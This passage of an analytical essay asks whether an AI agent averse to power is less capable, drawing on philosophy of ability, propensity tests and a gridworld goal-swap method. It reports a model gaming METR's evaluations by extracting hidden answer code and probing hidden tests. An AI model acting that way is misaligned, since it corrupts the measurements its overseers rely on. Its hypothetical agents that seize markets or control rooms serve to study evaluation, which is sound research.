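Consistent mistakes are also hard to interpret. The model whose answers are always one too high may be trying to add and getting it wrong, or it may be succeeding at another task, since "it gives one more than the sum" predicts its answers better than "it adds". If we always preferred the explanation that best fits the answers, we could never say that a model was making a consistent mistake. A model that worked out the sum and then added one in order to fail would give the same answers, but on O'Shaughnessy's account of trying, it wouldn't be trying to add.

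Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour doesn't settle which explanation is best, so their test can't separate two tasks that lead to the same outputs in all circumstances. Some tasks also allow no harmless changes to the input. In translation, for example, almost any rewording gives the model a different sentence to translate. They suggest that researchers may need to examine the computation inside the model that produced the answer. Finding that the model had computed 57 and then added one would be good evidence that it can add, whatever the reason for the last step.

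### One model, three time horizons

How non-attempts were treated made a large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

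GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to find out about the hidden tests of its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

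In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a run like this is directed at getting a good score and not at solving the problem, so an evaluator who follows their protocol would throw it out. The standard practice at METR is to count it as a failure. The organisation published estimates for both rules and for a third, on which cheating counts as success:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
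|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

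A smaller invented case shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model is given 20 long tasks. It works honestly on 8, solving 6 of them, and passes the other 12 by cheating. If we count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30% (6 of 20), which is right only if it would have failed all 12 without cheating. If we count cheating as success, the rate is 90% (18 of 20), which is right only if it would have solved all 12. If we discard the cheating runs, the rate is 75% (6 of 8), which is right only if it would have solved the 12 at the same rate as the 8. That is doubtful, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve otherwise.

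The figures of 30% and 90% are therefore better understood as limits on what the model could have done honestly. Evaluators need other evidence to judge where the true figure lies between them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on OpenAI's results from other tests and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

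In a test of the ability to gain power, it would be less obvious that evaluators should discard cheating runs. A model that extracts hidden files has gained access that nobody gave it, and someone worried about power might count this as a success. So evaluators have to decide in advance whether the model must corner the copper market by trading or may use any available means, including breaking into the exchange's computers.

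### Propensity as a band

The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its propensity to cheat, even though the aim was to measure its capability. In the model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose for propensities, success is likely when θ lies between the limits l and u. The full formula is:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ is again the logistic function, r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band. Using a′ instead of a makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the chance of success near one half at l and u. With a = 1, the chance at those points is always between 0.5 and about 0.57.

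These adjustments are needed because a narrow band doesn't make a task impossible for an agent with the right propensity. Suppose an agent must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the agent choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a much stronger preference for red would cause the same mistake. The band is narrower in the first case, but an agent that prefers blue should get both right.

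The adjusted formula still reduces to the capability curve as u goes to infinity, because a′ approaches a, and the second factor and the divisor both approach 1.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, which is the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They used about 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all easy enough that wrong answers should reflect a propensity rather than a lack of skill. The language model GPT-4.1 marked each question's band on a scale from −3 to +3.

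Twelve language models then answered these questions. Ten came from six families of open models, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered under seven instructions, ranging from an extreme bias one way to an extreme bias the other, and also with no such instruction. The estimate of a model's propensity is the value of θ that best fits its pattern of right and wrong answers.

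Most models' propensities shifted as instructed. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. But one model, Nemotron, hardly responded to instructions about introversion (correlation 0.12). An experimenter who instructs an agent to want power should therefore check that the instruction worked.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a program to predict this from ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities, and then added ratings for propensities. They measured its accuracy by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

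One trial used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text. For models with a neutral instruction, adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689. Another trial used six existing question sets, none designed around a propensity. When the program made predictions for a set it hadn't trained on, the propensity ratings raised its score by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same sets, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

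In these trials, propensities added only a little information beyond what capabilities provided. Most of the questions required a model to answer, not to act. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they leave those cases for future work.

### A task that requires taking power

None of the four propensities is an appetite for power, but we can apply the formula to one. Suppose a task requires an agent to take control of a city's copper supply without alarming the other buyers. An agent with too little appetite for power lets its chances go by, while an agent with too much moves early and unites its rivals against it. If the band runs from l = 0 to u = 2 and a = 1, the formula gives these chances of success:

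| Appetite for power (θ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 57% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 7% |

The table assumes that the agent has all the skill it needs. A simple way to include skill is to multiply each figure by the agent's chance of success when its appetite is ideal. Suppose this chance is 90% for a skilled agent and 10% for an unskilled one, and both start with an appetite of −2. The chance of failing every one of 100 independent rounds is then about 64% for the skilled agent and 95% for the unskilled one. Failing every round is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks skill. But if an instruction raises both agents' appetites to 1, we should expect about 90 successes in 100 rounds from the skilled agent and 10 from the unskilled one.

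An instruction that is too strong, such as an order to seize everything at once, could also make a capable agent look handicapped. At an appetite of 3, even a fully skilled agent tries to take control and fails 93% of the time, so an experimenter who looked only at its attempts might call it unable. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows for this because the agent needs to succeed under only one set of background conditions, and a prompt that urges patience might be enough. An experimenter should therefore vary the strength of the instruction.

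*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, two of which concern power. The need for power is a tendency to seek personal impact or control. Power as a value is a tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. The battery contains 216 questions for each.

Every question has one option that serves a stated objective, one that expresses a bias and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. In half of the questions, the biased option shows too little of the propensity. These are the useful ones for testing a power-averse agent, since they should show whether it declines power even when its objective calls for it.

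Romero and colleagues define the bands on the assumption that no lack of capability affects the choice, so the battery can't show whether an agent can gain power. But it could provide evidence of willingness that doesn't depend on success at a hard task. Experimenters could instruct a power-averse agent to seek control, use the easy questions to check that it had become more willing to do so, and then give it the copper task. If it still failed, lack of skill would be a more likely explanation than before.

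Nobody has yet shown that the questions are good enough for this. Romero and colleagues don't estimate the propensities of any AI system. They had one language model write the questions, with an intended band for each, and another assign bands without seeing the intended ones. Across all 28 propensities, the two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This is evidence that the two models applied the written scales similarly, but not that the questions measure an appetite for power. An agent might also choose control in a multiple-choice question but not seek it when trading in a market.

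## The view that an ability the agent can never choose to use does not count

Evaluators can discard the runs in which an agent doesn't try only if there are others in which it does. A power-averse agent might refuse every instruction to corner the copper market, whatever the wording, even though it would succeed if it tried. On the conditional analysis, this agent is able to gain power. Many philosophers reject this verdict because they think an agent that can't choose to do something can't do it.

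### The red candy

Keith Lehrer published the best-known case in 1968, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. Someone offers Lehrer a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, so he doesn't choose to take one. If he had chosen to, he would have taken one, since there is nothing wrong with his arm. But as things are, he is unable to touch them. He lacks the ability even though he would have taken one if he had chosen to, so having an ability must require more than the truth of that conditional.

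Roderick Chisholm had made a similar point a few years earlier with the example of a man who shoots someone. Suppose the man would have held his fire if he had chosen to, but could not have chosen to. Chisholm argued that the man then could not have held his fire.

This objection has a broader version. If everything has a cause, perhaps nobody could ever have chosen differently, and the conditional analysis is wrong about every ability that anyone leaves unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this version won't persuade defenders of the analysis, who usually adopted it because they think people have such abilities even if everything has a cause. Lehrer's case is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a theory of free will, and nearly everyone accepts that a phobia can stop a person from doing something.

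An agent's goal could have the same effect as the aversion in Lehrer's example. If no consideration could ever lead the agent to choose power, its knowledge and planning are like the man's healthy arm, because they work but the agent never uses them to gain power.

Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer by distinguishing psychological from non-psychological ability, a strategy the Encyclopedia traces to the philosopher Rogers Albritton. On this view, Lehrer has the non-psychological ability to take the candy but lacks the psychological one. The Encyclopedia objects that our ordinary notion of ability includes both. This is a good objection to a definition of the ordinary word, but someone asking whether a prohibition on power makes an agent a worse planner still has reason to keep the two apart.

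### What Luther could not do

Lehrer's patient might be glad to lose his phobia. An agent whose own goal rules out power has no such wish, so it is more like the people Harry Frankfurt described in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982). Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities told him to take back his writings. Luther knew he had the capacity to take them back, but he lacked the will to do it. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. It differs from addiction because the person does not want to overcome the constraint, or to become someone who would.

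In a later essay, Frankfurt imagined a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. She sincerely expects to go through with it, but when the moment comes, she finds that she can't. An agent could be wrong about its own will in the same way, so its prediction that it would or wouldn't take power on request is weak evidence.

Bernard Williams discussed similar limits in "Moral Incapacity" (1993), which considers people who say they can't do something, such as betray a friend, because of what they care about. Unlike a man who is physically unable to lift a weight, a man who is morally unable to betray a friend might well succeed if he tried, but he won't try.

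A moral incapacity, unlike a physical one, also depends on what the agent knows. A man too weak to lift a crate can't lift it by mistake, but someone who could never knowingly betray a friend may do so by repeating a remark he didn't know was a secret. Disgust also depends on knowledge, since a person who can't bring himself to eat rat might eat it if he took it for chicken. Williams distinguished moral incapacity from disgust by its connection with deliberation. The agent considers the reasons and concludes that he can't do the act, and this conclusion expresses his character.

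Williams's remarks suggest a way to examine an agent that refuses every open request for power. Experimenters could give a trading agent a series of customer orders that together require it to hold most of the copper in the market. If it makes the purchases skilfully and stops only when it notices what they add up to, its earlier refusals came from its will. If it bungles the purchases, it probably lacks the skill as well. This method tests only part of the skill, because some of the moves needed to defeat a determined rival cannot be presented as innocent.

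### Unable to will, or unable to do?

David Estlund denies that being unable to will something is the same as being unable to do it. In "Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy" (2011), he says that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. A professor may be unable to bring himself to dance like a chicken in front of his class, but the dance is easy and he is able to do it there.

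Estlund was replying to critics who reject demanding theories of justice on the grounds that people are too selfish to live up to them. If selfishness counted as an inability, a man who dumped his rubbish by the roadside could excuse himself by saying he was too selfish to do anything else.

This reply is convincing about the professor and the man with the rubbish, but less so about Lehrer's patient. Estlund was mainly concerned with ordinary selfishness, not phobias. His argument is also about what morality can require of people, whereas nobody needs to blame an agent for declining power.

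But a similar reason supports his view when measuring capability. If a strong enough aversion counted as an inability, an agent would become less capable as its aversion grew, even if it knew as much and planned as well as before. A developer could then report a fall in dangerous capability after changing only the agent's inclinations. Measuring capability and propensity separately therefore requires counting the aversion as part of propensity.

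Treating an inability to choose something as an inability to do it would also fail to show that a power-averse agent is worse off than others. Another agent could have the same knowledge and skill but never be able to choose to pass up an opportunity for power. By the same standard, that agent is unable to decline power. Each agent lacks one option, so the standard gives us no reason to call only the power-averse one handicapped.

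### Attempts to repair the analysis

Chisholm and several later philosophers tried to answer this kind of objection by adding to the analysis a condition that the agent also be in a position to try. In 1967, Chisholm proposed that nothing already in place should be sufficient to cause the agent not to try.

This condition is too weak, as Kittle shows with the story of Kasumi. At one o'clock, she is deciding whether to ride her bike or read a novel. She doesn't know that she has been entered in a prize draw, or that there is a 0.01% chance of a call at 1:05 telling her she has won a car. The call doesn't come. If she had tried to confirm her details at 1:06, she would have secured the car, and nothing beforehand guaranteed that she wouldn't try. By Chisholm's definition, it was in her power to claim the car, even though without the call she had no idea there was a car to claim.

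Christopher Peacocke proposed instead that the possibility of trying must be close, meaning roughly that we can't safely rely on the agent not to try. Lehrer's patient fails this condition because we can rely on him to leave the red candy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a patient whose aversion is a passing, unpredictable mood. While the mood lasts, she is as unable to take the candy as Lehrer's patient, but she could easily have been in a different mood, so the possibility of her trying is close.

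Peacocke's condition would also make an agent's abilities depend on its surroundings. We might safely rely on a power-averse agent never to try to gain power while its developer keeps it on a secure server. If thieves broke in and were about to retrain it, we could no longer rely on this. The agent would then have gained an ability before anyone had altered it.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, offer a more elaborate repair. On their account, an agent S can φ if some action A is open to S and S would φ by trying to do A:

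S can φ ⟺ there is a practically available action A such that (S tries to A □→ S φs)

An action is typically practically available to an agent who could reasonably conclude in favour of it when deciding whether to do it, which depends partly on what the agent knows. This condition is also meant to handle the red candy example. If a patient is so phobic that we can't entertain the possibility of his trying to take a red candy, then taking one may not be practically available to him, in which case the analysis correctly implies that he can't take one.

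The same account covers what Mandelkern and colleagues call compulsion, as in "Lara cannot but eat another cookie", which means that she would eat another cookie whichever of the available actions she tried. They suspect that claims of practical necessity, of the kind Frankfurt and Williams discussed, work the same way. Luther could not but stand by his writings, because every course really open to him ended with his standing by them. Similarly, a thoroughly power-averse agent cannot but decline power.

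Kittle replies that people can have phobias without realising it. Suppose the patient, whom Kittle calls Larry, doesn't know about his phobia. He can conclude that he should take a red candy, so taking one is practically available to him. But he can't try to take one. Frankfurt's mother is in much the same position, since she had already concluded in favour of adoption when she found that she couldn't go through with it.

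Kittle then generalises the objection into a dilemma. If the added condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, there will be more cases like Larry's. If it succeeds, the conditional is redundant. On the accounts he is criticising, trying to do something is just acting, under a description that leaves open whether the action succeeds, so a correct account of being able to try would already be an account of being able to act. Mandelkern and colleagues say they never meant to define ability in other terms, but Kittle thinks the dilemma applies to them anyway.

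He allows one way to avoid the circularity. Moore's original version was about choosing, which is a particular kind of act, so a defender could use the conditional for every other act and give a separate account of the ability to choose. The analysis would then no longer be fully general.

That is a real problem for a philosopher who wants a single definition of ability, but a small one for someone testing an agent. The tester can ask whether anything would lead the agent to choose power and, separately, how well it would do if it made that choice. Lehrer's case shows that even if the agent would do well after choosing power, there may be nothing that would lead it to choose power.

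### A model that always refuses

Harding and Sharadin's account of what language models can do has the same problem if refusal training works so perfectly that no prompt ever gets a model to try to produce hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the claim "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true or false, because by "trying" they mean only that a certain explanation best fits the model's output.

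Their testing procedure gives no answer in this case because it discards every output that isn't an attempt, and here that means all of them. It would be trivially true that the model succeeded every time it tried, but this would be equally true of a model that couldn't write a sentence.

Harding and Sharadin suggest they could borrow the idea of practically available actions. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it. A perfect refuser has no chance of producing an attempt at hate speech, so no such attempt is available to it, and it counts as unable to produce hate speech.

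The probability that a model will attempt something is very close to what we mean by its propensity. If we measure availability by that probability, even ordinary refusal training would make writing phishing emails much less available to a model, and so would seem to reduce its ability to write them. Harding and Sharadin wanted to avoid that conclusion.

They could avoid this by counting an action as available whenever its probability is above zero. But the usual method of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so every text the model could write would be available, including the hate speech. A model that picks its tokens this way could then never refuse perfectly. Very rare attempts can also matter in practice. A model that makes a real attempt once in a million responses will make about a thousand in a billion.

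If a company runs a model that always refuses to produce hate speech, and runs it unchanged, it can treat the refusal as equivalent to inability, because the model produces no hate speech either way. It can't treat them as equivalent if it is worried that thieves might retrain the model.

The argument from the will shows that if a power-averse agent can't choose power, then in one ordinary sense it can't gain power on purpose, and it won't while its will stays the same. This helps us predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that the agent knows less or plans worse than one that wants power.

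### Scoring an agent by its rewards

A different argument ignores the agent's will and looks at its results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in "Universal Intelligence" (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a simulated market. The intelligence of an agent π is:

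Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards a trading agent for filling its customers' orders and has K = 1, so its weight is 1/2. The other rewards the agent for cornering the market and has K = 2, so its weight is 1/4. Real programs for simulating markets would be far longer, but only the ratio between the weights affects the comparison. The table compares an agent that is willing to corner the market, a skilled agent that declines to, and a clumsy agent that tries and always fails.

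| | Weight | Willing and skilled | Power-averse and skilled | Willing but clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for filling orders | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for cornering the market | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Υ | | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The skilled agent loses about 31% of its score by declining power. If we swap the two weights, the willing agent scores 0.625 and the power-averse agent 0.225, a loss of 64%. The power-averse agent could also lose reward in the first environment. If a dominant market position makes it easier to fill orders, the agent might collect only 0.7 there, and its total under the original weights would fall to 0.35. Power is useful for many goals, so we should expect an agent that does without it to lose some reward in many environments.

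By this measure, the power-averse agent is less intelligent. But it gets the same score as the clumsy agent, even though it may know how to corner the market. Legg and Hutter's measure suits agents that pursue whatever reward an environment offers, because a low total for those agents reflects a lack of skill. An agent that doesn't want some of the rewards will leave them uncollected however skilled it is, so its total measures its results but not its capability.

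### Selection against narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, argues that competition will eliminate agents with narrow, fixed goals. It grants that a brilliant agent devoted to making paperclips is possible, but predicts that once many agents have competed and improved themselves, the winners will have goals that lead directly to more intelligence and more options. It takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land.

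Part of the argument is that a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, takes extra work to keep. The agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must also hold on to the goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival whose only goal is to become more capable can skip this work.

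An aversion to power might need even more upkeep. Each time the agent discovers a new way of influencing people, it has to decide whether that way counts as power. If this takes effort away from its other tasks, it will do them slightly worse, even with no competitors. That would be a genuine handicap, and it would count against the strong orthogonality thesis, since Arbital's version makes no exception for extra difficulty in staying loyal to a goal. But the essay doesn't estimate how much effort this would take, and for a capable agent it could be tiny.

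The rest of the argument concerns who wins, and outcomes can differ hugely without any difference in skill. Suppose two equally skilled trading agents start with the same amount of copper and each earn 10% a year on what they hold. One reinvests everything. The other is averse to power, so it hands most of its earnings to its owner and its holdings grow by only 4% a year. After 50 years, the first agent holds about 94% of their combined copper.

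Critics on the forum replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which minds would survive competition. Some goals are more likely than others to survive, but the essay's claim about competition could be correct without refuting the thesis.

A power-averse agent may also fail to win a contest because it never entered. A chess player who stays at home wins no tournaments, but this isn't evidence that she plays badly. To learn about her skill, we would have to get her to play.

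Winning isn't a reliable sign of intelligence either. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings well, and suggested that many simple agents that copied themselves quickly might beat very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. If that is right, selection favours intelligence only in some contests.

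The essay treats another objection as the crux, namely that an agent with a narrow goal might need to win only once, if it could then stop every rival from catching up. It answers that staying in control would be a hard problem that demanded constant intelligence. Either way, a power-averse agent can't protect itself by seizing control, because its goal forbids it. Selection should therefore work against it more than against an agent that will do anything to make paperclips, unless people protect it or keep choosing to build more like it.

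The essay reports no experiments, but it lists results that would count against its view. One such result would be finding that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

Losing can eventually reduce an agent's capability, because computing hardware is a resource and an agent with more of it can compare more plans before it acts. If two agents start equal and only one buys more hardware, that one may become the better planner. The power-averse agent would then be less capable because of its goal, and so handicapped. But this takes time, and it won't happen if an owner supplies both agents with the same hardware. An experimenter can check whether it has happened by comparing how well the agents plan, which is a better guide than how much they own.

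### An agent that cannot change its goal

Another contributor to the forum argues that any agent with a permanently fixed goal is crippled, because an agent that can never stop wanting paperclips can end up with fewer of them than a rival. For example, a powerful trader might inspect every agent's code and burn down the factory of any agent that can't stop wanting paperclips. An agent that could give up the desire would save its factory and go on producing.

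One reply was that a sensible paperclip maker would rewrite its goal if this led to more paperclips. The contributor then narrowed the claim to agents that cannot change their goals. Another reply was that the orthogonality thesis holds wherever results depend only on what an agent does. The trader in the example punishes the agent for its code, however well it behaves. A different trader could just as easily burn down the factories of agents that can change their goals, so examples of this kind don't show that a fixed goal is a disadvantage in general.

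Some realistic situations, however, do reward an agent for what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI system might have reason to change its own goals to cooperate and bargain better. Suppose a supplier and a trading agent can share a profit of $100 if they agree on how to split it. The supplier can read the agent's code and sees that the agent cares only about money, so the supplier offers $1, knowing that the agent will prefer $1 to nothing. If the agent could visibly rewrite itself to reject any offer below $40, the supplier would do better to offer $40. The agent would get $39 more without becoming better at trading.

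An agent that can't rewrite its goals lacks this move, which is a real limit on what it can do. How much the limit matters to a power-averse agent depends on whom it deals with. A supplier who knows that the agent will never try to buy up the supplier's business has less reason to offer good terms, but customers may be more willing to trust such an agent with their money and passwords. An agent that can't stop wanting power has the opposite problem, because it can't credibly promise to leave a partner's business alone.

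## The view that ability and goals cannot be told apart, and the goal-swap reply

Most observers see only what an agent does, so they have to work out its goal and its competence together, though a supplier who reads its code may be able to see what it wants. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difficulty with an example about pizza. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple, Alice has done badly and Bob has done well, but we can tell only because we know what each of them wanted.

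We usually infer what people want by watching what they do and assuming they are competent. If Alice orders pineapple every week, we conclude that she likes it. But to judge whether she is competent, we have to assume what she wants. A critic can therefore object that the distinction between an unwilling agent and an unable one is circular. We call an agent skilled but averse to power because we assume it is getting what it wants. We could equally assume that it wants power and is bad at getting it. Watching for longer doesn't help, because each further day without power fits both descriptions.

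### Many planners, one pattern of conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. The person also has a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner includes all the person's intelligence and all their biases. A planner and a reward function explain the conduct if:

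p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Any goal is therefore compatible with any conduct, provided we are willing to attribute a strange enough planner.

Some ambiguity about goals is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version we attribute to the agent. Other ambiguity disappears if we can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The goal is still undetermined, and observing more behavior would not settle it.

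### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as we do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They construct absurd explanations that do very well by this measure.

One absurd explanation of an agent's policy π combines a planner that always produces π with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so the agent wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, so the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Written as a program, each explanation is barely longer than a program for π alone. These explanations are about as simple as possible, because running any planner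 on its reward function has to produce π, and so no explanation can be much shorter than a program for π.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't help us choose between an explanation and its opposite. If we reverse every reward and replace the planner with one that does as badly as possible by the new rewards, the agent behaves the same way, and the program describing it needs little more than two extra minus signs. So for an agent that never takes power, "a skilled planner with a reward against power" and "a perfectly backward planner with a reward for power" are about equally simple explanations.

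Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that sensible explanations of human conduct are longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to include the strength of every bias a person has. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Their conjecture may not hold for an artificial agent with a short, tidy program. But even then, the sensible and absurd explanations would be about the same length, since we can always add a line to the same program that relabels its output as a reflex.

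*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* observes that turning a pattern of behaviour into a goal of the form "do what this model of me would do" always makes the description more complex. This is true, but the extra line is too small an increase to rely on. Program length depends on the programming language, and switching to another reasonable language could easily reverse a one-line difference.

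Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out the reflex and the greedy planner. But one could get around this requirement by using the reflex in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half.

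Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. When a neighbour never runs for office, we assume that she doesn't want to, not that she is trying to get elected by staying at home. That assumption is reasonable because we know a good deal about people. Making the same assumption about an artificial agent is riskier when nobody fully understands its design.

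### Swapping the goal in a gridworld

The theorem limits what we can learn from an agent's conduct under its own goal. Experimenters who can change the goal get more evidence. In a goal swap, they replace an agent's goal while leaving its knowledge and its planning as they were. A gridworld, a small map of squares on which a program moves one step at a time, shows how this helps. Here is an invented one:

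| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Start | Open | Control room | Open | Delivery point |

The agent has to carry a parcel from the start to the delivery point. Anyone in the control room can lock or unlock every door in the building, so entering that room gives the agent power. The control room has doors on the left and right but none to the square above. The agent earns 10 points for delivering the parcel, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 the first time it enters the control room. The trial ends on delivery or after 20 moves.

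The agent has a map and compares routes before it sets off. The direct route takes 4 moves and scores 10 − 4 − 100 = −94. The detour along the top row takes 6 moves and scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent takes the detour every time. The explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe all predict this choice. Suppose experimenters then change the penalty of 100 for entering the control room to a reward of 100, without changing the map or the planner.

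| Planner | Original reward | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Penalty for the control room | Detour | Enters the control room on its second move |
| Backward (picks the worst route) | All the skilled agent's rewards reversed | Detour | Wanders for 20 moves, avoiding the room |
| Reflex (ignores rewards) | None | Detour | Detour |
| Greedy (looks one move ahead) | 1 point for each move of the detour | Detour | Picks its first move arbitrarily |

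The four agents behaved identically under their original rewards, but the new reward makes them behave differently. The skilled agent now scores 10 − 4 + 100 = 106 by walking straight through the control room. It found the way without any help, so it must have been able to find it before the reward changed.

The backward planner can enter the control room, although it looks unable to. If experimenters reverse all the new rewards, so that entering the room again gives a reward of −100, the route through the room becomes the worst one, and the backward planner takes it. An agent that reliably gets the opposite of what its reward favours has to know as much as one that gets what is favoured. Experimenters should therefore test an agent with both a new goal and its opposite.

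This also answers a critic who maintains that our skilled agent is really a backward one and that we have misread the sign of its rewards. On either reading, the agent enters the control room under some setting of the reward numbers, so the critic and the experimenters can agree that it is able to enter without settling what it wants.

The greedy planner could also reach the control room if experimenters gave it a point for each move along the direct route. But then the experimenters would have done the planning, so the new reward should specify a result and leave the agent to find the way.

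Experimenters can swap an agent's goal only if they know which part of the agent is the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player called Alice, who may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. She calls a bet. In one version of her program, she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program seems to reveal what she wants. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the parts of a brain or a trained network aren't labelled.

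### What avoiding power requires an agent to know

The gridworld agent could enter the control room after the swap because it already knew where the room was. It had needed this knowledge to stay out. If its map had shown the control room as an ordinary square, the direct route would have seemed to score 6, better than 4, and the agent would have gained power by accident. Its two-move detour is evidence that it knew about the room.

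A single detour could be a habit. But if experimenters rearrange the building 50 times and the agent always delivers its parcel by the shortest route that avoids the control room, knowledge is a much better explanation. A program that does nothing also never gains power, but its record is far less informative because it never does a job that takes it close to power.

A trading agent that has to keep its share of the copper supply below 30% is in a similar position. It must predict how its share will change when a rival sells and notice when two of its suppliers belong to the same company. An agent trying to corner the market would need to make the same predictions.

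However, avoiding power takes less knowledge than acquiring it. Suppose the control room has a lock with a four-digit code. To stay out, the agent needs to know only that the door leads to power. After the swap, it would walk to the door and have to guess the code. If each guess takes one move, it has time to try 18 of the 10,000 possible codes, so its chance of getting in is less than 0.2%.

Skills that improve with practice are even less likely to be present after a goal swap. An agent might never bluff a rival because it knows that bluffing sometimes leads to control of a market, and so never learn to bluff well. After the swap, it would know that it needed to bluff but would do it badly.

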